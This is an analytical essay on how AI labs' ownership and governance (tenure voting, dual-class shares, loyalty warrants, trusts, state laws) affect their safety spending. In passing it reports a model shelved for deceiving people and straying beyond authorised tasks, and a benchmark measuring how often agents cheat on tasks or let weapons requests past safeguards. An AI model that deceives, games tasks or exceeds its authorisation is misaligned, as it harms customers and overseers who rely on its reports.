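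The argument is stronger if it also counts the risk to the lives of the fund's clients. Suppose a saver has $1,000 invested in a lab through a pension, and a safety project would cost 0.5% of the lab's value, or $5 of the saver's money. If the project cut the saver's own risk of dying by one in a million, it would be worth the $5, since American regulators value a reduction of that size at more than $10. Most savers would presumably agree, but fund managers cast the votes, and they judge a company by its financial returns.

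If a rival lab would cause half of the harm anyway, the project prevents only 150 of the harm to others, and the share an owner must bear at a 10% discount rate doubles from 38% to 75%. This may be why people build AI even though they would bear the harm themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan's article on the risk factors, and he would die with everyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a lab which refused to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

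### How shareholders have voted on AI

The investment firm Arjuna Capital filed shareholder proposals asking Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to report on the risk that their AI tools would spread false information, a harm that falls mostly on outsiders. The proposal received about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft in December 2023, and about a sixth at Alphabet and Meta in 2024.

Support for the report at Meta was stronger than its sixth of the total vote suggests, because Mark Zuckerberg casts about three-fifths of the votes. That sixth is at least two-fifths of the votes cast by everyone else. Many outside shareholders, surely including some diversified funds, wanted the report.

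The largest and most diversified funds were less supportive. Vanguard reported supporting none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in the year to June 2024, which included all three votes. BlackRock supported about 4% of such proposals worldwide. If owning the whole market made fund managers care about harm to outsiders, these two should have been among the strongest supporters.

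Microsoft's shareholders were more willing to support a proposal about risks to Microsoft itself. In December 2024, more than a third of the votes favoured a report on where the company gets its AI training data, over which copyright owners and regulators can sue it. The difference fits the two-project example, but it may have other causes, since the proposals had different sponsors and wording.

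These votes are only a partial test. Arjuna asked for reports, not spending, and a fund may refuse a public proposal but press the company in private. The proposals also concerned false information, which is a different danger from an AI system that escapes its owner's control. Still, extra votes for the largest index funds would have lowered the recorded support. Suppose the three biggest index-fund managers owned a fifth of Microsoft, all voted no, and were the only holders to register for extra votes. If every share voted, support of 20% would have fallen to 14% at a vote multiple of 3 and to 7% at a multiple of 10.

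### Where the pressure on labs comes from

Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the people who control the leading American labs, so they have few ways to force a lab to cut its safety work. Anthropic states on the cover of its filing that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Shareholders can still lower the share price by selling, which matters because labs pay staff partly in shares and may need to issue more. Tenure voting doesn't change the effect of selling on the price.

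Rivals are a more plausible source of pressure. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends heavily on having the best models, and warns that their abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Amodei blames commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were then private companies with unusual boards, while Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belonged to listed companies with powerful founders, so pressure from impatient public shareholders can't explain why all four retreated. The labs may instead have feared falling behind one another, or found that their original promises were unworkable.

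Anthropic's plans give a rough idea of how far a lab will go alone. Amodei wants a rule that would make every leading lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. No shareholder can outvote Anthropic's founders, yet its planned wait is less than a quarter as long as the one it thinks every leading lab should adopt.

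Customers can cut back on a lab's products faster than shareholders can replace its board. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz still calls the quarter a struggle compared with OpenAI's, and blames a period of problems with the quality of Anthropic's models. Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can reduce their use relatively quickly. This pressure pushes a lab to release its next model sooner, but it also rewards the lab for building agents that don't delete other people's files.

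One customer, the American government, wanted fewer restrictions. It wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warns investors that other customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

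Anthropic kept its restrictions even though it lost a government customer as a result. Its corporate structure may have helped, but the company was still private when the dispute began, so we can't tell from this episode how public shareholders would have reacted. A patient shareholder might have supported or opposed the decision, since government contracts can last for decades.

Suppliers and lenders are harder to refuse because they have contracts. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mills explains that if Anthropic missed certain obligations, it could default on other agreements too, have to repay debts early and lose access to the computers it depends on.

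Suppose a lab with long-term contracts for computing power postpones a model for a year to make it safer. Its revenue falls short, but it still has to pay what it owes under the contracts. A shareholder who planned to stay for twenty years would want to avoid a default even more than one who planned to sell next week, and so might press just as hard for the release.

Anthropic isn't close to that point. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The remaining cash would cover a delay of months, but not the commitments if sales stopped growing.

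Staff and the public push in the other direction. On the day Anthropic listed, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more capable AI, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had said that Anthropic was not a safe lab. None of them needed shares to put pressure on the company, though resignations are a greater threat than protests to a lab that competes for researchers.

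### Two labs that waited

OpenAI was still private when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October, but the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes this explanation to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

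A private company whose board a foundation appoints may find such a decision easier than a listed company would. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because few businesses want to give work to an agent that deceives them. The replacement model, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived about seven weeks later and had the lowest cheating rate of any model in the tests described below. OpenAI may have been paying for a project like the first one in the example, which earns back its cost.

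Anthropic made a similar choice eleven days after it listed. On November 30, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei described the decision as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

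The shares opened about 7% higher. At the offering price, 7% of Anthropic's existing shares is worth about $77 billion, so investors didn't treat the loss of six weeks as a disaster. If impatient shareholders always punished caution, the price should have fallen.

But one morning's trading can't show that they approved of the delay. There were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors may have bought the shares because they thought Anthropic's technology was further ahead than they had realised. They may also have liked that the legislation Amodei proposed in the same essay would slow his rivals too.

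Anthropic had earlier told investors that it delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The two announcements may partly describe the same delay. Either way, protecting the weights keeps competitors as well as criminals from getting Anthropic's main asset, so a purely selfish owner could have approved it.

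Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue growth. It adds that its directors' duty to the public may conflict with shareholders' returns and lower the value of the shares. These warnings protect the company from lawsuits if it puts safety first, so they are not a forecast that it will. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and concluded in October that it would not slow down alone. The November delay suggests he was partly wrong about that, although it lasted only six weeks.

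### No lab publishes its safety budget

None of the leading labs appears to publish how much it spends on safety each year. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but gave no percentage. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

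Anthropic says that dozens of its technical employees moved to alignment, security and related work in recent months, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following them from the teams that build its models. One hundred people is roughly 2% of its workforce of about 5,300. Outsiders cannot tell whether the total is large without knowing how many employees worked on safety before.

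The biggest cost of AI safety might be delayed revenue, which doesn't appear in a safety budget. Moving 100 engineers to safety work, at $1 million each a year, would cost $100 million a year. If all of Anthropic's growth depended on new models, and a six-week delay pushed all its future revenue back by six weeks, revenue growing 45% a quarter would be about 16% lower at any later date while that growth lasted. At the third quarter's revenue, that is about $2.7 billion a quarter. This is an upper limit, because old models still attract customers, but even a tenth of it would exceed the engineers' pay.

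Even long-term shareholders would struggle to defend safety spending without these figures. They could see that a model came out late, but not whether the lab had spent the time on safety or had failed to make the model work. A lab could also halve its safety team without telling its voting shareholders.

### Do shielded labs have better safety records?

If insulation from shareholders protects safety, labs with more of it should have better safety records. The newest independent ratings across the industry are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Outside experts grade nine companies for the index. The table shows five of them and who controlled each in July, when the institute published the ratings.

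| Lab | Who controlled it | Place among nine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private, with a trust that appointed directors | 1 |
| OpenAI | Private, with a non-profit foundation that appointed the board | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders hold ten-vote shares | 3 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares | 4 |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | 7 |

Anthropic ranked first for safety with only a C+ (2.66), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

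All five labs in the table had strong protection from ordinary shareholders, yet they ranked anywhere from first to seventh. No leading American lab has scattered owners and one vote per share, so the ratings lack a comparison group and can't show whether shielding helps. They show only that it doesn't guarantee a good result. Rankings also changed without a change of control. Between two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth under Zuckerberg, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Musk.

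The two labs at the top each had a body with a public mission and the power to appoint directors. If the order were random, two given labs would take the first two places only one time in 36. This is weak evidence that what the people in control want to achieve matters more than how hard they are to remove. But the founders of both labs said from the start that they worried about AI's dangers, and people with that worry are more likely both to create such a body and to hire safety researchers. A pattern like this is also easier to notice after seeing the results.

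Part of it may come from the scoring. Experts graded the companies on governance and accountability as well as technical work, so a lab with an independent trust could gain marks just for having one. eWeek cautions that the scores also cover transparency and published policies, and do not establish how safely a particular model behaves.

The grades also differ by the kind of harm. On the American scale, where a C counts as 2 and a D as 1, the nine companies averaged about 1.3 for the harms their products already cause and only 0.4 for existential safety, their preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, and six failed, according to the Future of Life Institute. Labs may do better on present harms because customers and courts notice them. A danger that nobody has yet faced is also harder to plan for.

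Testing the models themselves avoids crediting labs for good intentions. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. Its reward-hacking test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Two others measure how often attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons get past a model's safeguards. Cheating mainly hurts the customer, while a safeguard failure on weapons mainly hurts everyone else. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

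| Model | Cheating on tasks | Chemical weapons safeguards broken | Biological weapons safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's best model does ten times better than Google's on cheating, four times better on chemical weapons and about twice as well on biological weapons. The gap is widest on cheating, where safety benefits the customer most, although two companies are far too few to establish a rule. Google doesn't neglect people who aren't its customers either, since its model cheats its users more often than it lets an attacker get past its safeguards.

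On the cheating test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. This again favours the two labs with mission bodies, but it is again weak evidence about shielding, because Musk's control of xAI is at least as secure as anyone's control of Anthropic.

Cheating rates differ just as much within a single company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although Alphabet's owners and voting rules were the same for all three. Since ownership can't explain this almost eightfold difference, training methods, model size and the time spent on testing must account for a lot of the differences between companies too.

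A better comparison would follow one lab through a change of owners. The July ratings came out four months before Anthropic listed, so the next edition will make this possible. It will be a single case, however, and Anthropic's listing didn't give public shareholders much control.

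## Would other protections work better?

A lab that has not yet gone public can protect its safety spending in several ways besides tenure voting. These differ in whether they block pressure from impatient shareholders, whether they direct the people in charge to use the resulting freedom for safety, and who can correct those people.

| Protection | Does it block shareholder pressure? | Does it direct effort towards safety? | Who can correct those in charge? |
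|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure voting | Partly, if insiders own a large stake | No | Other shareholders, unless insiders have a majority |
| Dual-class shares | Yes | No | Almost nobody until the extra votes expire |
| Money for long-term holders | Only if it changes who owns the shares | No | All shareholders |
| Twice-yearly reports | A little, at most | No | All shareholders, with less information |
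| Slower-vesting pay | Only if managers don't fear dismissal | No | The board and shareholders |
| Trust or foundation | Yes, if it controls the board | Yes, if its mission is specific and its members defend it | Sometimes a court or state attorney general |
| Legal duties | No, but they limit what managers can cut | Yes | Lawmakers, regulators and courts |

### Dual-class shares and expiry dates

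Dual-class shares protect founders' control better than tenure voting would, because founders keep their extra votes even if every other investor stays for decades. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX and controls more than 80% of the votes. He can use that control to expand or close down safety research at xAI.

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, reports that 37 of the 90 companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had dual-class shares. That is 41%, up from 7% in 2000. The table shows average returns over the first three years, minus the return on the whole stock market or on similar companies.

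| Companies that listed in 1980–2024 | Number | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | +13.8% | +18.6% |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | −15.4% | −2.4% |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | −17.1% | −12.1% |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | −25.8% | −13.8% |

Relative to similar companies, dual-class technology firms outperformed single-class ones by 21 percentage points, but in other industries the gap was less than two points. Extra votes may help only where outsiders struggle to judge a founder's plans. The gap in technology may also reflect a few enormous successes, which can raise the average even across 309 companies.

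Any advantage of dual-class shares seems to fade. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, matched dual-class companies with comparable single-class ones. At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies' Tobin's Q was 14% higher on average. Seven to nine years after listing, they had started to trade at a discount.

The early premium came mainly from companies with younger founders in senior positions, whose ideas may have needed the most protection. The later discount was largest where the wedge between insiders' voting power and their ownership stake had widened. Adams and Ferreira report that insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% over eight years, while the wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. Cremers and colleagues warn that insiders' extra votes may not have caused either effect, because companies in high demand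 can get both a high price and founder-friendly terms.

Kim and Michaely (2019), as summarised by Adams and Ferreira, found a similar decline in value. As dual-class companies aged, they also became less innovative relative to other companies, and their investment responded less to good opportunities. So freedom from shareholder pressure did not keep these companies investing well for the long term. Twenty years after first surveying the evidence on value, Adams and Ferreira still regard it as inconclusive.

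Chief executives of dual-class companies can still lose their jobs. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) compared 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Each year, about 7.0% of chief executives at the dual-class companies left for reasons other than a sale, compared with 7.6% at the others, but the dual-class companies were half as likely to be bought. A founder who steps down can keep the high-vote shares and choose a successor, so a new chief executive doesn't necessarily mean a new policy.

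One remedy is an expiry date, on which every share reverts to one vote unless outside shareholders agree to an extension. Cremers and colleagues' evidence favours holding that vote seven years after listing. Only about a fifth of companies give up their dual-class structure on their own within a decade. Adams and Ferreira report that Kim and Michaely found some kind of expiry clause in two-thirds of dual-class companies. Unlike a fixed date, most of these clauses took effect only if the founder transferred shares or sold below a certain stake, so founders could avoid triggering them.

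Founders with the power to demand extra votes can usually refuse an expiry date on those votes. An expiry date also brings back short-term pressure, because a founder who needs investors' approval next year has a reason to raise profits this year.

### Paying investors to stay

A company can reward long-term shareholders with money instead of votes. Bolton and Samama's *L-Shares* (2012) proposes loyalty shares that come with a warrant, the right to buy more stock at a fixed price. Shareholders receive the warrant only if they hold the share for a set time, such as three years. If they sell sooner, neither they nor the buyer gets it.

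In one example, a company has 10 million shares worth $100 each and promises a warrant worth $2 per share to investors who hold their shares long enough. Investors with a tenth of the shares qualify. The warrants cost $2 million in total, which lowers the value of every share by 20 cents. The long-term investors gain $1.80 per share, or $1.8 million in total, and the other shareholders lose the same total.

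If holders of half the shares qualified, the price would fall by $1 and the long-term investors would gain only $1 per share. If everyone qualified, nobody would gain, just as extra votes cancel out when every shareholder earns them.

Warrants largely avoid the control problem because each new share carries one vote and its buyer has to pay for it. In another of Bolton and Samama's examples, long-term investors with 10% of a company end up with 10.9%. If the company does badly and its share price falls, the warrants become worthless. Investors then have no reason to keep their shares, so an activist can buy them and challenge the managers. Bolton and Samama also doubt that votes are much of a reward, since long-term investors often don't use the ones they have.

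They argue that patient owners could raise the company's value by enough to repay the short-term holders, but they only give examples and don't test the claim. After the French tyre maker Michelin cut its dividend in 1991, it gave extra warrants to shareholders who kept their shares for another two years. This shows that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the scheme changes managers' decisions.

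Warrants can also encourage risk, because they gain value when the share price rises but can't be worth less than nothing. Suppose a cautious plan would make a $100 share worth $110 for certain, while a reckless plan would make it worth either $160 or $40, with equal odds. An investor with one share and a warrant to buy another for $100 would have $120 under the cautious plan and an average of $130 under the reckless one. With the smaller reward in Bolton and Samama's first example, where it takes ten warrants to buy one share, the investor would have $111 under the cautious plan and an average of $103 under the reckless one. An AI lab that used warrants would need to keep the reward small enough to avoid favouring reckless plans.

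### Fewer reports and slower pay

In 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. This would give managers fewer short-term targets, but the research is mixed on whether it would increase investment.

*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) examined American companies that moved from yearly to twice-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Investment fell substantially when companies reported more often. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found almost no effect on investment when Britain began requiring quarterly reports in 2007 or when it stopped in 2014. Fewer than a tenth of the companies had given up quarterly reports by the end of 2015.

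The British result is the better guide to what would happen now, because Britain dropped its quarterly reporting requirement in a modern stock market. If most American companies also kept reporting every quarter, the pressure would hardly change. Investors could also keep judging an AI lab by each new model, regardless of when the lab reports.

Many investors oppose the change to semiannual reporting. Most of those surveyed in one poll preferred quarterly reports (Cohn, 2026, *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*). The CFA Institute and other professional bodies warned that investors would be less well informed (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). Keep It Quarterly, which campaigns for people to send public comments, says more than 200,000 were submitted and 99% were against the change (*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'*,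 2026).

The United States tried twice-yearly reports and then went back to quarterly ones (Persson, 2026, *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*). In mid-October the SEC was still finalising the rules on its 2026 agenda, according to *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?* (Ouseph, 2026).

Boards can also encourage managers to think further ahead by making them wait longer for the shares and options in their pay. But this may make managers more short-sighted, according to a 2011 paper by Laux that Bolton and Samama cite, because managers who lose their unvested pay when the board dismisses them have more to fear from a bad year.

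Suppose a manager has $10 million of shares that vest in four years and are lost if the manager is dismissed before then. Cutting a safety project would reduce the risk of dismissal from 20% to 10% but make the shares worth 5% less. The manager can expect $8 million by keeping the project and $8.55 million by cutting it. If dismissed managers kept their shares, the figures would be $10 million and $9.5 million, so keeping the project would pay more. Deferred pay therefore works best when managers can keep it after an honest failure. Even then, it gives them no reason to prevent harm that doesn't affect the share price.

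### Mission-based control

Becoming a public benefit corporation lets a company's directors put safety ahead of profit, which can be risky in an ordinary company. *AI Governance*, an essay from the venture capital fund Variant, describes how a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist in 2010 because the founders had used it to protect the company's culture at a shareholder's expense.

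However, allowing a company to pursue a public-benefit mission doesn't oblige it to do so. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company, can sue a Delaware company for neglecting its mission. According to Variant, no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first public-benefit corporation law. Shareholders can also usually remove the public-benefit status by a simple majority vote. Variant cites research by Jens Dammann, who found that only four of the nineteen public benefit corporations on American stock markets required a larger majority to weaken their mission.

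A trust or foundation that controls the board is a much stronger protection. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but holds about 77% of the votes, in shares it can't sell. Investors have bought the other shares knowing they would never control the company. Variant cites research by Thomsen and Hansmann in which foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as similar investor-owned ones, took less risk and survived longer. Founders may tend to give already stable companies to foundations, but the research at least suggests that foundation control doesn't ruin a business.

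Trustees can also make mistakes, and shareholders usually can't remove them. In 2002 the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, and Pennsylvania's attorney general had to sue to stop the sale. A foundation may also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI's foundation can stop a dangerous release, but doing so could reduce the value of its roughly $130 billion stake in the company.

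Who appoints trustees matters as much as what powers they have. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority to defend the brand's social mission. In late 2025 the brand's new owner, Magnum, decided that the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them. The dispute is now in court.

Variant recommends giving a mission body the right to block specific actions, such as releasing a model that has crossed a defined risk threshold. A court can check whether a lab passed a named safety test far more easily than whether it advanced human well-being. A test written into a charter in 2026 could be useless by 2028, though, so the charter should let the mission body update it.

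A lab also has to make sure that such a lock can't be bypassed. The advertising company The Trade Desk had a rule that required two-thirds of the votes for certain changes, but a Delaware court let it move to Nevada with a simple majority because the rule didn't mention moving. Variant warns that investors may pay less for a company they can't control. But Anthropic sold more shares than planned at a price above its target range, so a well-known lab can evidently adopt stronger protection than most start-ups can without putting off investors.

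### Laws that bind rivals too

A trust can make one lab careful, but it can't stop customers from leaving for a less careful rival. A law that applies to every lab can reduce those lost sales. The second safety project in the earlier example cost 100 and saved the lab 26 at a 10% discount rate. If 80 of the 100 were sales lost to rivals, and a law made those rivals take the same precaution, the cost would fall to 20 and the project would pay for itself.

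California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require similar frameworks from January 1, 2027, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and will give them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

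These laws depend on regulators and courts, not shareholders, so they can protect people who own no shares. But the labs write their own safety frameworks and can easily publish weak ones. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine that small doesn't outweigh the profit from releasing a model early. The laws would have more effect if outside tests could delay a release.

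Stricter rules could also protect leading labs from competition. Variant notes that Anthropic was ahead when it called for a coordinated slowdown, which would keep its competitors behind. This is a reason to let independent officials set the tests, but it doesn't reduce the danger. A national rule wouldn't cover labs that operate only abroad, and lawmakers may take years to agree on one.

Laws and voting rules can support each other. If larger fines or legal liability made labs pay for more of the harm they cause, tenure voting would give more votes to shareholders who expected to still own shares when those payments came due.

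### A tenure-voting rule for an AI lab

A lab that still wants tenure voting should combine it with a mission body that can block dangerous releases, because giving long-term shareholders extra votes doesn't by itself make them prioritise safety. The lab should write the voting rule into its charter before listing, while it still can.

Long-held shares should carry three votes each. If they carried ten, and long-term funds failed to register their shares, the rule would mainly help insiders, who could keep a majority of the votes with less than a tenth of the shares.

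Two years is a sensible waiting period because the average hedge fund or mutual fund sells its shares sooner, while the average pension fund holds them for longer. A four-year wait could leave new investors without extra votes until after a lab had made its most important decisions.

Time before the listing should not count, or founders would start with three votes per share while the public had one. But tenure voting would then protect nobody for the first two years. A lab that expects dangerous decisions in that time should rely on the mission body's veto, and could elect its board in three classes to slow a challenger.

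The lab should track shares held in street name, rather than leaving this to the investor. For European loyalty shares, Bolton and Samama suggest giving the original shares a separate security code, which the investor's bank or broker changes when the investor sells. The company can then count long-held shares without learning who owns them. A tenure plan would have to extend this to later buyers and let a pension scheme keep its extra votes when it hires a new fund manager.

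Insiders' extra votes should start only when outsiders have earned extra votes on at least a fifth of the company's shares. This would give managers a reason to make registration easy. Funds that dislike tenure voting could refuse to register, but the company would then keep one vote per share.

The charter should also prevent extra votes from raising the combined share of founders, managers and directors above a third of the votes cast. Opponents could then remove the board with three-quarters of the remaining votes. This would protect the board in an ordinary dispute, but not in a near-unanimous revolt. A separate limit for each person would do little at a lab with seven founders. Suppliers and business partners that compete with the lab should get no extra votes, however long they hold their shares.

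The rule should expire seven years after the listing unless outside shareholders, with one vote per share, renew it. Dual-class companies begin to trade at a discount after seven years, and insiders can't postpone a fixed date by holding on to their shares. Share prices are only a rough guide to when protection stops helping safety, so a lab might prefer an earlier date. But new investors have to wait two years for their extra votes, and if the rule expired after three years, they could use those votes in only one or two elections.
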